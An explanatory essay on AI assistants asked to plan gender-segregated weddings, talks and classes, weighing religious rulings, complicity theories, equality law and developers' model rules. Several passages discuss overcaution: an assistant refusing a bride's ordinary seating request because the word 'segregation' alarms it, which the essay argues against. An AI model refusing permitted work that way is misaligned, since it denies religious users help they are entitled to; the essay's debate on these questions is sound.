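# AI help planning gender-segregated weddings, conferences and classes

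## What people ask for and why it is disputed

A bride asks an AI assistant for a seating plan for 220 guests in one hall, with the men's tables on the left, the women's on the right and both sets of parents near the front. An assistant is a deployed AI model that answers requests or carries out tasks such as booking, drafting and registration. Helping with most seating plans is uncontroversial, but this one involves gender segregation, which means arranging an event so that men and women are both admitted but sit, enter, work or study apart. Many Orthodox Jewish and Muslim families hold weddings this way, and congregations, student societies, conference organisers and teachers sometimes want something similar. People disagree about whether an assistant that helps with such events is doing an ordinary job or taking part in a wrong.

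Using AI to plan a wedding is no longer unusual. *Future of Marriage*, a report on 2026 trends by the American wedding company The Knot Worldwide, found that 36% of engaged couples were actively using AI in their planning. The company surveyed only 228 couples, so chance alone could move that figure about six points either way. The Knot (2026) puts the share a year earlier at about 20%. *The AI Wedding Planning Guide*, from the rival planning site Zola, reports that 54% of couples use AI "in some way", mostly for administrative tasks; Zola surveyed more than 11,500 couples. For *Are Australian couples using AI to plan their wedding?*, Easy Weddings asked more than 4,000 couples how much AI influences their planning and called the answer undramatic. These companies all sell to the wedding trade, and they asked about couples in general, so their figures don't show how often people ask AI for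 help planning separate sides for men and women.

### The forms segregation takes

In the simplest arrangement, men and women share a room and sit on either side of an aisle, in full view of each other. A bride whose story appears on MuslimMatters, an American Muslim site, had a wedding like this, with the couple on a stage in the middle. Front-and-back seating puts the men in the forward rows and the women behind them. This layout has a precedent in prayer. One reader of the same site cited a hadith, a report about the Prophet Muhammad, in which an old woman prayed in a row behind the men. Unlike front-and-back seating, an aisle can give both sexes the same view of the stage.

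A curtain or screen goes further, because it keeps men and women from seeing each other as well as from mixing. Orthodox Jews call the partition a mechitza. *The Laws of a Mechitza* describes synagogues that seat women in a balcony or in a section of the ground floor marked off with dividers. At the strictest Hasidic weddings, the partition has no gaps, and the bride and groom each have their own head table. Perfect Muslim Wedding's *Understanding Segregation at Islamic Weddings*, a guide for guests, mentions floral walls eight to ten feet high, heavy drapes and wooden screens. It also describes a looser arrangement in which families eat together and only the dance floors and prayer areas are separate.

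Some people want men and women in separate rooms or areas. Wisconsin Muslim Journal reports that Danya Alzein, a Chicago dental student, married at home in June 2020 with a little over 100 guests, the men in the front yard and the women in the back. Such separation is seldom total, since the bride's father, brothers, grandfathers and uncles may join the women's party.

Organisers can also separate people by time. A swimming pool may admit women in the morning and men in the evening, and a race can start men and women at different times. Online, a teacher can run separate video classes for men and women, or split one class into breakout rooms. Either way, participants are sorted at registration.

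### The reasons organisers give

Muslim brides who choose separate celebrations often give a practical reason. A woman who observes hijab covers her hair and body in front of unrelated men, so she can uncover when none are in the room. Runna Othman, who married near Chicago in 2017, told Wisconsin Muslim Journal that she wanted to wear a sleeveless gown and have her hair done. She also said her guests could dance the debke hand in hand, which many of them would not do in front of men outside the family. Amin Kholwadia, who founded an Islamic seminary in the Chicago suburbs, called the arrangement a "time out" from the rules that govern mixed company. A groom in the same article said the men's dances would lose something with women watching.

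The right layout depends on why the guests are being separated. A bride who wants to uncover needs a full screen or a second room, and an aisle between two blocks of tables is useless to her. A family that only wants to follow custom at the ceremony may be content with the aisle. An assistant that plans side-by-side seating without knowing the reason may therefore defeat the purpose. These testimonies, though, come from people who chose a separate wedding and were happy with it, so they are good evidence that some women want this for themselves but very little evidence of how the other guests felt.

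Modesty is the broader reason, and both Jewish and Muslim authorities debate how much separation it requires. *Separation Anxiety* (Mallin, 2003) traces the Jewish custom to the Talmud, which describes a balcony that kept men and women apart in the Temple during a festival, to prevent frivolity. Rabbis disagree about whether the rule applies to weddings. Rabbi Moshe Feinstein required a partition in synagogues and at mandatory public gatherings, but classed a wedding as optional. Rabbi Yehuda Henkin limited the requirement to prayer. In *Sefer Chasidim*, however, Rabbi Judah HaChasid ruled that a special wedding blessing, "that there is joy in His abode", should not be recited if men and women sit together. Rabbi Mordechai Jaffee later replied that people in his day did recite it, since men had grown used to seeing women. Mallin, writing in an Orthodox feminist journal, favours allowing mixed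 seating.

An Orthodox teacher writing in The Jerusalem Post calls separate wedding tables a recent social norm "parading as Halacha" (Jewish law), and says that mixed seating was usual outside Hasidic circles until the 1980s. He objects that separate seating takes away one of his few evenings with his wife and keeps young people who might marry each other from meeting. Rabbi Ya'akov Ariel takes a middle position in a passage in Sefaria's *Mechitza III*, writing that Jewish tradition looks unfavourably on mingling but that the law never required complete separation in every situation.

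Muslim rulings vary just as widely. Dar Al-Ifta's *Gender mixing*, an answer from Egypt's official fatwa body to a 2003 question, permits men and women to attend a marriage contract ceremony together if they keep to the rules of modesty. Al-Qudah (2011), in *is it OK to have a mixed gathering on the dinner*, answered an engaged couple who disagreed over a simple family dinner with no music or dancing. He told them that men and women must be completely separate, because a wedding is private and some women uncover at one. IslamOnline's *Mixed gatherings for weddings* permits mixing on conditions, including no physical contact and no revealing dress, but adds that people now commonly fail to meet them. A scholar at IslamQA prefers separate rooms, or failing that a screen, but thinks the screen is unnecessary if everyone dresses properly. He also suggests that most Muslim weddings don't observe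 this etiquette at all.

Custom at worship varies too. Bagby (2022), in *American Muslim Women in Mosques*, found that two-thirds of American mosques separate women with a divider or put them in another space, a share that has barely changed since 2000. Among African American mosques, 66% have no divider, compared with 31% of immigrant mosques. Bagby counted a mosque as having no divider if women could choose between the main prayer space and a place behind a barrier, so some of these mosques do have a partition.

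Given this much disagreement, an assistant should not assume that a Muslim or Orthodox couple wants men and women on separate sides, or tell a bride who does want this that her religion doesn't require it. Some authorities agree with her and some don't, and she may have reasons unrelated to what any of them say.

Many people want single-sex company for non-religious reasons. Organisers of women's races, gym sessions, coding workshops and professional breakfasts cite safety, the confidence to try something or speak up, and the chance to make contacts in trades where men hold most of the senior posts. *Fake weddings in Pakistan signal a cultural shift* (Bari, 2025) describes an all-women party in Islamabad that had the trappings of a wedding but no marriage. Women could dance freely there, which is close to what Othman wanted.

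### Segregation and exclusion

The Islamabad party excluded men, so it was not segregated in the sense defined above. Exclusion means keeping one sex out of an event, role or benefit altogether, rather than seating it apart. Both exclusion and segregation occur in religious and secular settings. A women-only networking breakfast is an example of exclusion, while a wedding with a curtain between men and women is segregated.

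The practical difference between excluding women and segregating them can be small, as a charity run in London in October 2025 shows. According to The New Arab's *How 'sexist' was the East London Mosque's male-only charity run* (2025), the mosque opened its race to men, boys of all ages and girls under 12. Women and older girls could only watch. Muslim Women's Network UK thought the event was probably lawful, but pointed out that women could have started at a different time or run in separate groups. Either change would have made the race segregated instead of exclusionary and let women run. The mosque said it had not held women's races because of low take-up, and promised to hold them in future.

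An event can both segregate and exclude. A synagogue that seats women behind a partition (a mechitza) admits them to the service, but if it also follows the Orthodox custom that bars them from reading the Torah aloud, it excludes them from a role. Beliefnet's *Good Separation* (2000), an essay by a writer who sees real value in the mechitza, distinguishes the two and argues that Jewish law did not originally bar women from reading. An assistant can meet the same distinction in routine work such as a conference programme, where one message may contain two instructions with separate effects: "Women sit on the right" and "women may not put questions to the speaker".

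### User, operator and host

The user is the person making the request. The operator is the business that built the product on the model and set its instructions, such as a wedding-planning site. The host is whoever decides how the event is arranged: a couple, a family, a congregation, a society, a university, an employer or a state body. In the opening case, the bride is the user, and she, the groom and perhaps their four parents are together the host. When a university secretary asks for a lecture-hall plan, she is only the user and the university is the host.

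The companies that make AI assistants have defined the roles of user and operator in some detail. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* ranks instructions by whether they come from OpenAI, developers (called operators here) or users. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith call such parties "principals" and distinguish them from third parties, whose interests Claude should consider without taking instructions from them. Wedding guests are third parties in this sense, as is a host who isn't the one using the assistant.

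Hosts don't always agree among themselves. One member of the couple who wrote to Al-Qudah wanted complete separation and the other wanted a mixed dinner, and an assistant would normally hear from only one of them. Guests have opinions too. Under the MuslimMatters article, one reader asked why women who wanted to sit apart couldn't have their own table while others sat with their families. The reply was that the host's comfort decides, and that nobody forces a guest to accept an invitation. That is a fair answer for a cousin's wedding, but it would be much weaker for a compulsory class.

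### Advising and acting

If the assistant gives the bride a seating plan, she can still move tables, show it to her mother or throw it away. Axios' *AI do?* (2026) reports that couples begin with AI and then pay people, around 13 vendors on average, to carry the plans out, so several people are usually involved between the draft and the wedding.

An assistant that can act for the user might book the two rooms, send men and women invitations that name different entrances, or run a registration form that sorts guests by sex. Its mistakes then affect people who never spoke to it. If it guesses sex from first names, a guest called Noor, a name used by both men and women, may get directions to the wrong door. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers both mistaken assumptions and errors in execution, and recommends clarifying questions where an action depends on what the user really intends. Askell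 and Carlsmith warn against checking in more than a simple task needs. A question is worth the bride's time before 220 invitations go out, but usually not before a first draft.

Askell and Carlsmith also hold a model to a higher standard for what it does unasked than for what someone instructs it to do, and they generally treat direct harm as worse than harm that comes about through another person's free choice. They compare a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. If a bride asks for separate sides for men and women and the assistant, unprompted, puts all the women's tables by the kitchen doors, the assistant is responsible for that placement. Still, the line between advising and acting is less clear than the locksmith comparison suggests, since a floor plan that a venue follows exactly has about as much effect as a booking the assistant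 makes itself.

### The two worries

Critics worry that an assistant that plans segregated events is helping to subordinate women. Separate provision is often worse for them. Bagby notes that in mosques with a women's mezzanine, only the front row of the mezzanine can see the imam, and women up there find it very difficult to take part in a class below. *Religion, patriarchy and food*, in The News Minute, reports that some people in Kerala see no discrimination in separate dining at Muslim weddings, while others see a conservative idea of how women should behave in public. Social pressure makes this harder for outsiders to judge. The teacher in The Jerusalem Post observes that added strictness quickly becomes the norm, and that people who don't conform are then seen as lesser or even sinful. An assistant that produces such plans for anyone, instantly and without comment, makes the norm a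 little easier to maintain. Few of these critics are hostile to religion. The Beliefnet essayist, who grants that some concerns about the mechitza are legitimate, suggests that men and women might sit apart for prayer and together for Torah reading and study.

The opposite worry is that an assistant will deny religious people a service it gives everyone else. It will seat guests by language or age, or keep feuding uncles apart. Fahima Mahomed, a media commentator who spoke to The New Arab about the London run, said the Muslim organisers were using a right that other religious groups "quietly" enjoy, and noted that Race for Life, a secular charity event, was women-only for years. Refusing to help can also exclude people. Ali, in *Attending nikah ceremonies where there would be pardah issues*, advised a Muslim against attending a close relative's wedding where men and women would share a room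 without a partition, so a mixed plan can keep strict guests at home. Askell and Carlsmith deny that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe, and they list judging a request harmful by its surface features as a fault in a model. The word "segregation" has a terrible racial history, and a model that reacts to the word may turn away a bride who wants to dance with her hair down but help another user plan a ladies' night.

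Both worries can be right, but about different requests. The bride is asking for something she wants for herself, and her guests can stay away. A student who arrives at a public lecture and finds a barrier across the room did not ask for it. Such cases still occur. Bored Panda's *University Under Fire After Segregating Men And Women With Barrier* reports that a British students' union was investigating one in December 2026. Theories of complicity, which concern responsibility for knowingly contributing to someone else's wrong, help only once it is clear that somebody is doing wrong, and a request for separate tables doesn't establish that by itself.

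## Deciding whether help would be complicity

A helper can be complicit only if someone else is doing wrong, an act philosophers call the principal wrong. If the bride with 220 guests wrongs nobody by putting the men on the left and the women on the right, an assistant that draws her plan shares no blame, however much of the work it does.

### Whether separation is wrong in itself

One argument against gender segregation is that it sends a demeaning message. In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that treating people differently wrongs them when it demeans them, that is, when someone whose position gives the act force marks them as lesser. She compares a headteacher who sends pupils to the left or right of a hall by surname with one who sends them by race. The pupils walk the same distance to similar chairs in both cases, but only sorting by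 race demeans anyone. On this view, history and custom give the act its meaning, so the organiser's motives don't settle whether it is wrong. Critics can point out that many traditional defences of gender segregation rest on the idea that women are a distraction men need protection from.

Another argument is that people who sit apart lose the chance to meet, even if both halves of the room are equally good. The English Court of Appeal accepted a version of this argument in 2017, in a case about Al-Hijrah, a mixed Islamic school in Birmingham that separated boys and girls for lessons, breaks and trips from the age of nine. The judges held that the school discriminated unlawfully against both girls and boys, because each pupil lost the chance to mix with the other sex. The ruling didn't depend on showing that the girls' lessons were worse. But those children spent years apart, and it would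 be hard to argue that a three-hour dinner causes the same loss.

Defenders reply that separation often gives people something they can't get otherwise. A woman who wears hijab can uncover in a women-only room, and a congregation can pray as its members believe they should. If both sides get the same view, food and chance to speak, defenders think the arrangement ranks nobody below anyone else. They also point out that many women ask for separation. Hellman's own test supports them here because it depends on what an act means in context, and separation means something different at a women's swimming session than at a lecture where the men have the front rows.

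When women ask for separation, their request is good evidence about them but not about other women, some of whom would rather sit with their husbands. Critics add that people sometimes endorse customs that demean them. That point is hard to apply fairly, because an assistant that discounts a bride's stated wish on the assumption that her religion shaped it is itself treating her as lesser.

Separating the sexes does not seem wrong in itself. It becomes wrong when the host gives one sex worse places, cuts people off from something that matters to their work or education, or imposes separation on people who have not agreed and can't easily leave. What counts as agreement needs more discussion, because a guest's silence may mean several things.

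### The comparison with racial segregation

The obvious objection is that Americans once defended racial segregation in much the same terms. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that separate schools are inherently unequal, even if their buildings and teachers are supposedly equal, partly because separation gave black children a feeling of inferiority. Defenders of gender segregation need to explain why "separate but equal" is acceptable for sex if it was a sham for race.

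Part of the explanation is who wanted the separation and why. When the court upheld segregated railway carriages in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), Justice Harlan observed in his dissent that everyone knew the law was meant to keep black passengers out of carriages that white passengers used. Black passengers had not lobbied for separate carriages, whereas women do ask for women's carriages, prayer halls and gym sessions, and often have to press reluctant men to pay for them.

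Racial segregation and gender-segregated seating also differ in their effects. Racial segregation divided whole communities, so money, schooling and political influence could accumulate on one side and stay there. Men and women who sit apart at a wedding usually go home together. The distinction is weaker for a professional conference. If men hold most of the senior posts in a trade and the women eat lunch in another room, the women lose introductions that could have led to jobs, which is much closer to the harm that racial segregation did.

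British law also treats segregation by sex differently from segregation by race. Under section 13 of the Equality Act 2010, segregating someone by race automatically counts as treating them less favourably. Parliament wrote no such rule for sex, so a claimant has to show what she lost, as the inspectors did in the Al-Hijrah case. American judges have also left some room for separate provision, but they check closely whether it is equal. In *United States v. Virginia* (1996), Justice Ginsburg accepted that physical differences between the sexes are enduring, but rejected the separate women's programme Virginia had offered instead of admission to its military college because it was far inferior.

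Sometimes the comparison fits very well. On certain Israeli bus lines that served strictly Orthodox neighbourhoods, women boarded by the rear door and sat at the back, and some passengers abused women who refused. The novelist Naomi Ragen and others took the matter to Israel's Supreme Court, which ruled in 2011 that nobody could impose the arrangement. Passengers could still choose to sit apart, but the buses had to carry notices that passengers could sit anywhere. An assistant should likewise check whether a request would give one sex worse seats and whether anyone would enforce the seating, because the word "segregated" in a message isn't evidence of either.

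### Three accounts of the helper's share

Suppose the host is doing wrong. How much of it belongs to the helper?

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz asks whether the helper has a participatory intention, meaning an intention to do one's own part in something that a group does together. His best-known case is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference, and a crew member could truthfully say that the city would have burned without him. Kutz holds him accountable anyway, because he meant to do his part. Large events also involve many helpers, and on Kutz's account a printer cannot excuse himself by saying that another printer would have printed the signs. The account is more lenient toward a firm that rents chairs to anyone who pays, since the firm is not trying to play a part in the host's plan.

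It is unclear how to apply this to software, because people disagree about whether an AI assistant has intentions. One workable substitute is to ask whether a human event planner who did the same job, knowing the same facts, would be acting as a member of the organising team. If so, the people who deployed the assistant have put it in that position, whether or not it has intentions.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. They consider how grave the principal wrong is, how responsible the helper is, and how central the helper's contribution was. Responsibility depends on how freely the helper acted and how much they knew about the wrong and their own contribution to it. Roughly speaking, the three factors are multiplied, so a very low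 value for any of them pulls the product down, and further blame is added if the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A helper can therefore be complicit without wanting the wrong to happen. Lepora and Goodin also think that complicity can be the right choice overall, as when aid workers stay in a refugee camp even though their food also feeds the militias that control it, because leaving would starve the refugees.

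Catholic moral theologians had worked on the same problem for centuries. They say that a helper who shares the wrongdoer's bad intention cooperates formally, which is never permissible. A helper who contributes without sharing the intention cooperates materially, which may be permissible if the help is remote enough from the wrong and the reason for giving it is good enough. They treat material help that forms part of the wrongful act itself almost as severely as formal cooperation. A servant who holds the ladder while his master climbs through a window to rape a woman doesn't share his master's aim, but his help is close to the crime. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the view that such a servant commits no mortal sin if he helps knowingly but from fear of serious loss.

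These accounts disagree most about replaceable help. Lepora and Goodin judge a helper less harshly if the contribution hardly mattered, and Kutz does not. This matters for AI because a host can nearly always get a seating plan elsewhere. Replaceability seems a reason to worry less about any one plan, but it can't be a complete defence, since every supplier could use the same defence and the women would still be seated at the back.

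### Four jobs for one public talk

We can compare what the accounts imply by applying them to the same wrong. Suppose a society advertises a talk as open to everyone but has decided that women must sit in the last five rows, and stewards will move any woman who sits further forward. The event involves no act of worship, nobody has consulted the women, and the organiser has told the assistant all of this.

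The organiser might only ask the assistant to explain where the custom comes from and which scholars support or reject it. The explanation contributes almost nothing to the seating. A journalist or a woman deciding whether to attend might ask for the same explanation, and the organiser may learn from it that many religious authorities don't require what he is planning. An assistant has no reason to refuse under any of the three accounts. It would have a reason if he wanted a script for stewards to use on women who object, because the script would be part of the enforcement.

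Drawing the seating plan comes closer to complicity. The organiser could sketch it in five minutes, so Lepora and Goodin would rate its centrality low. For Kutz, it doesn't matter how easily the plan could be replaced, and a planner who knows about the stewards and marks the rear rows "women" is doing part of the job. Better than refusing, the assistant can run the two blocks side by side from front to back, which keeps men and women apart without putting every woman behind every man. This removes the inferior seats but not the compulsion, so the assistant should also suggest a block where anyone may sit.

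Writing a notice that reads "Women must sit in rows 12 to 16" is worse than drawing the seating plan, although both are only documents. The plan shows the organiser where the chairs go, but the notice is addressed to the women and is how the society makes them sit there. In the theologians' terms, the help has become part of the act. An assistant can leave out the order and write the rest of the notice, with the time, the speaker and directions to the hall.

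The registration bot contributes most to the segregation. It asks each person's sex, offers women only the rear rows and turns down anyone who asks to move. It applies the rule to every woman who registers, with no steward present who might feel embarrassed and let somebody through. Stopping it would also make a difference, because the society would need another way to sort people. On all three accounts, an assistant should decline to run this bot, but it can offer to run one that lets people choose their own seats.

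The contrast between the plan and the notice shows that how serious the assistant's involvement is depends on how directly its work affects the people wronged and how much is left for someone else to decide, not simply on whether it advises or acts.

### Section 112 and the problem of software

British law has a similar rule. Under section 112 of the Equality Act, a person must not knowingly help another contravene the Act's main rules, which cover services, premises, work, education and associations. A couple who seat their own guests at a private wedding are not serving the public, so in most cases neither they nor anyone helping them would contravene the Act. But a society that forces women to the back of a public talk is probably breaking the law.

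The section continues the effect of older discrimination statutes, under which the House of Lords decided two useful cases in 2001. *Anyanwu v South Bank Student Union* held that help counts if it is more than negligible, even if it is not substantial. In *Hallam v Avery*, police officers warned Cheltenham council about a Romany family's booking of a hall for a wedding reception, and the council imposed conditions on the family. The judges held that the officers had not aided the council's discrimination, because they had supplied information and the council had then made its own decision. That supports the line drawn above between explaining a custom and writing the order.

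Helpers have a defence if they reasonably relied on a statement that the act was lawful. "Everyone is happy with it" would not be enough, because it is not a statement about the law. "Our solicitor has confirmed that this is allowed" might be, although it is easier to believe about a prayer hall than about an open lecture. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly makes a false statement that the act is lawful commits an offence. The maximum fine is level 5 on the standard scale, which is now unlimited in England and Wales.

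An assistant is not a legal person, so it can't break section 112 or rely on the defence. The society is most likely to be liable, since it commits the principal wrong, and the employee or officer who typed the request may be liable too. Section 111 of the *Equality Act 2010* also forbids one person to instruct another to discriminate against a third, which would apply to a society that orders its stewards to move women. An instruction to a program probably isn't an instruction to another person, but this hardly helps the society, because a court could treat the program as the society's tool.

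The operator's liability is harder to determine. The operator is a legal person and its product gave the help, but section 112 requires knowledge, and perhaps nobody at the company ever saw the conversation. A company plainly knows what the help is for if it sells a "women to the rear" setting, or if it keeps the bot running after receiving complaints about a particular event. The law is unsettled for cases between these and complete ignorance. The developer that trained the model is usually even less directly involved, and a general awareness that someone will misuse a product is unlikely to count as knowingly helping a particular host.

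Courts elsewhere have been unwilling to let companies blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a rejected job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against the company whose software screened applications, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. That ruling only let the case proceed, and it concerned American employment law. Still, an operator whose bot assigns the seats at a public talk could also face a legal claim, not just the society.

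### Developers' rules on harm and discrimination

Askell and Carlsmith's January 2026 constitution for Claude lists considerations for weighing a possible harm, and several match the philosophers' factors. They include proximate cause (the idea behind the locksmith comparison), counterfactual impact (for instance, whether the requested information is freely available), whether anyone consented, and how vulnerable the people involved are. For the public talk, counterfactual impact favours drawing the plan, while proximate cause weighs heavily against running the bot. Askell and Carlsmith illustrate consent with a user who risks only their own interests, but an organiser can't consent on behalf of the women in the back rows.

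Their advice on false context resembles the reliance defence. If a user lies to get help, the user takes on at least part of the responsibility for the resulting harm, as long as the model interpreted what it knew sensibly. They also suggest imagining that 1,000 different people sent the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. Most people who ask for men on one side and women on the other are probably planning a wedding or a religious gathering, so the sensible policy is to help. A request for a notice ordering women to the back of a public lecture has far fewer innocent purposes.

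The constitution has a more definite rule on discrimination. By default, Claude should never facilitate "clearly illegal actions against users", whatever an operator instructs, and illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics is one of the examples. This default protects users, not third parties such as wedding guests, so it does not cover a woman who has never used the assistant but whom an organiser puts on a seating plan. If she registers through the society's bot, she is the user and the society is the operator, so the default applies, as does another against demeaning users.

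Claude must still consider guests whom the default doesn't cover. Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude not to cause third parties significant harm on an operator's instructions, and they include equal and fair treatment among the values it must weigh. They compare the model to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. A guest's protection therefore depends on how serious Claude judges the harm to be. This probably protects the women at the public talk well enough, but it is less predictable than a default.

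In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Mor, Abend and colleagues think the constitution's reliance on broad standards is mostly a strength, but they warn that standards leave room for biased decisions by whoever applies them. They also regret that it never mentions human rights, although an earlier version cited the Universal Declaration. Naming those rights would give guests firmer standing, but it wouldn't settle many disputes about seating, because human rights law protects both equality between the sexes and the freedom to practise a religion with others.

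OpenAI relies more on explicit rules. The fairness section of its Model Spec says that an assistant helping people make decisions shouldn't discriminate on protected traits "unless legally or contextually required". In the section's example, the assistant grades the same proof twice, once under the name Mike and once under Maria, and should give identical scores. This rule governs the assistant's own judgments, so the assistant shouldn't give women worse tables when nobody asked for that. It is much less clear that the rule stops it from helping a bride separate her guests by sex. The section also requires the same standards in similar situations, which protects a religious host as much as the guests.

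The section on illicit behaviour has more bearing on complicity. The assistant must refuse to facilitate such behaviour, and improving a user's existing plan counts as facilitating. When a user's intent is unclear, OpenAI normally wants the assistant to assume good intentions and help, and it forbids asking about intent merely to decide whether to refuse. So the assistant may ask the organiser whether the talk is open to the public, since the answer would change the layout, but it shouldn't question him about his motives. OpenAI has revised the Spec since publishing this wording in October 2025. The Spec's December 2025 and August 2026 entries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to these two sections, though they include some small unspecified edits.

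Two of the Spec's examples resemble the notice for the talk. If a user asks for a flatmate advertisement that ends "No white people", the assistant should write the advertisement without the exclusion and explain that the exclusion would be discriminatory. If the user wants "No parents", the assistant should simply include it. Neither example involves sex, and advertisements for a female flatmate are common, so it would be rash to infer that OpenAI regards "women only" as equivalent to "no white people". The method still suits the notice, because an assistant can write the legitimate part and tell the user that it has left out the order to sit at the back.

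These rules do not authorise an assistant to police social customs. OpenAI bars it from pursuing its own goal of acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the assistant should write it without first demanding an ethical justification. It would be inconsistent for the assistant to demand one from a couple who want a curtain between men and women at their wedding.

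### When the refusal is the discrimination

Refusing also carries moral and legal risk. A business that turns customers away because they are Muslim or Jewish discriminates against them. A blanket refusal to plan gender-segregated weddings would apply to everyone but mainly affect observant Muslims and Orthodox Jews. Under British law, this is indirect discrimination unless the business can show that the policy is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Preventing women from being forced into worse seats is a legitimate aim, but a policy that also denies help to a bride who wants a women's dance floor would be hard to defend as proportionate.

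Two well-known court rulings protect some refusals. In *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018), the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously for a Christian family's bakery in Northern Ireland that had declined to ice a cake with the words "Support Gay Marriage". The bakers would have refused the same cake to a heterosexual customer, so they objected to the message and not to Gareth Lee, the gay man who ordered it. The judges held that the law couldn't compel them to express an opinion they deeply disagreed with. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that Colorado could not force Lorie Smith, a web designer, to create wedding websites for same-sex couples. Smith had sued before she offered wedding websites to anyone. The majority treated her designs as her own speech and noted that she would serve gay clients on other projects. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent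 that the court had, for the first time, given a business open to the public a constitutional right to refuse to serve members of a protected class.

Both cases concerned a religious supplier who objected to a message about same-sex marriage, whereas here a secular company would be turning down a religious client. The reasoning can still apply. A company that won't let its assistant write "Women must sit at the back" is refusing particular words, and it can show good faith by refusing them to a golf club as well as a mosque. A table plan for a Muslim wedding expresses very little, so refusing to draw one looks much more like refusing the customer. American companies face a further difficulty because courts have not settled whether an AI model's output is the company's speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case,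 to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

Both rulings also concern only what the law may force a supplier to do. Neither implies that the bakers or the designer would have been complicit in wrongdoing if they had done the work. A company that wants to justify turning away the bride with 220 guests would still have to say whom she is wronging.

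## Checking whether participants consent

If the bride with 220 guests is wronging anyone, it is probably a guest who didn't want to sit apart and had no good way to avoid it. She isn't wronging a guest who knew about the plan and liked it. The assistant will rarely hear from either kind of guest.

### What consent has to include

Segregation is voluntary when participants consent to it. A woman who arrives at a lecture, finds a curtain across the hall and sits where a steward points has complied, but she may not have consented. To consent, she has to know about the arrangement early enough to stay away or raise it with the organiser. She also needs a mixed option, meaning seats, sessions or tables open to people who would rather not sit apart, and she must be able to choose it without serious consequences.

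Organisers can fail to give proper notice by accident. The couple's cousins may understand "traditional seating" on an invitation, while the groom's colleagues only find out what it means at the door. If the bride plans to uncover her hair, a mixed table can't go in the women's room, so it has to go on the men's side of the partition or in a third space. Putting it beside the toilets would penalise guests for choosing it. Social consequences are harder to judge. Mild disapproval is not serious, but a student who owes most of her friendships to a religious society may have a lot to lose by being the only woman at the mixed table.

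A private wedding can fall short of these conditions without wronging anyone. A guest who comes after reading on the invitation that men and women will sit apart has accepted the seating, even if there is no mixed table. But the bride's sister can't realistically stay away, so a formal right to leave doesn't help her much, and the couple have more reason to ask what she wants.

Hosts can't assume that devout women want separation. The Islamic Society of Britain (ISB, 2024) points out that the Prophet's mosque had no screen, with men praying in front and women behind. A woman who follows that model might be happy to pray behind the men but still object to a curtain at a lecture. The Society also defends women who speak to mixed audiences, and suggests that a man troubled by desire when he hears one can leave, which makes the person with the stricter view responsible for acting on it.

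### What the host can vouch for

The bride's request shows the assistant what she wants, but the assistant has only her word about the groom and often has no information about the guests.

A host's statement that "all the women prefer it" is still some evidence, because she knows them and the assistant does not. How strong it is depends on how she found out. A bride who has been to a dozen weddings in the same two families has a good idea of what her aunts like. The secretary of a student society that advertises a talk to the whole campus can't know who will come, so anything he says about the attendees' preferences is a guess.

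### The talk at the University of the West of England

On Friday 27 November 2026, the Islamic Society at the University of the West of England (UWE) in Bristol held a two-hour talk on the university's Frenchay campus. The speaker, Michael Doward, is a personal trainer, podcaster and convert to Islam who has an online following as "Brother Dowie". A large black screen divided the men from the women. In a video he posted on TikTok, Doward panned across the room, pointed out the "brothers" and the "sisters", and asked whether anyone had forced the sisters to sit there. According to Bored Panda, some voices behind the screen answered "no", another said "yes, send help", and the men laughed. Enikos' *Βρετανία* (2026), a Greek report that draws on The Telegraph, says Doward defended the separation as the women's own choice, based on their religious beliefs.

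The women's answers are some evidence that they consented. Several had a chance to complain and said that nobody had forced them. One asked for help, but she was almost certainly joking, and it would be unfair to the society to treat her joke as a plea. But a woman who seriously asked for help would have struggled to make anyone in that room understand that she meant it.

The question had other weaknesses. Doward was the invited speaker, he was filming, and he asked after everyone had sat down. A woman who disliked the screen would have had to contradict him in front of her friends and an online audience, and any woman who had stayed away because of it wasn't there to answer. He also asked about force, but a woman can end up behind a screen without being forced, because only men are sitting in front of it and nobody has told her she may join them. It would be more useful to know whether the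 society had announced the screen in advance and whether a woman could have sat on the other side of it.

Enikos reports that the university is investigating possible sex discrimination, while Bored Panda attributes the investigation to the students' union. The university and the union may both be investigating. The *External Speakers Policy* (2025) of the Students' Union at UWE covers outside speakers at events that affiliated societies hold in any venue or online, so the union has grounds to examine the talk. The outcome will depend largely on whether the separation was voluntary, which is the test in the equality regulator's 2014 guidance for universities.

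The best-known critic of the event is Baroness Shaista Gohir, a Muslim member of the House of Lords. A UK Parliament committee transcript identifies her as chief executive of the Muslim Women's Network. That group thought the East London charity run was probably lawful, but she is more critical of this event. Novinky's *Na akci muslimského spolku na anglické univerzitě dělila muže a ženy zástěna* (2026), a Czech news report, cites her view that the society may have broken sex-equality law. The Belgrade newspaper Politika's *Истрага због одвајања студенткиња параваном на исламском догађају у Британији* (2026) reports her warning that women must not be invisible in the name of religious custom. An aisle between two blocks of seats would have addressed her complaint about invisibility, but not necessarily her legal concern.

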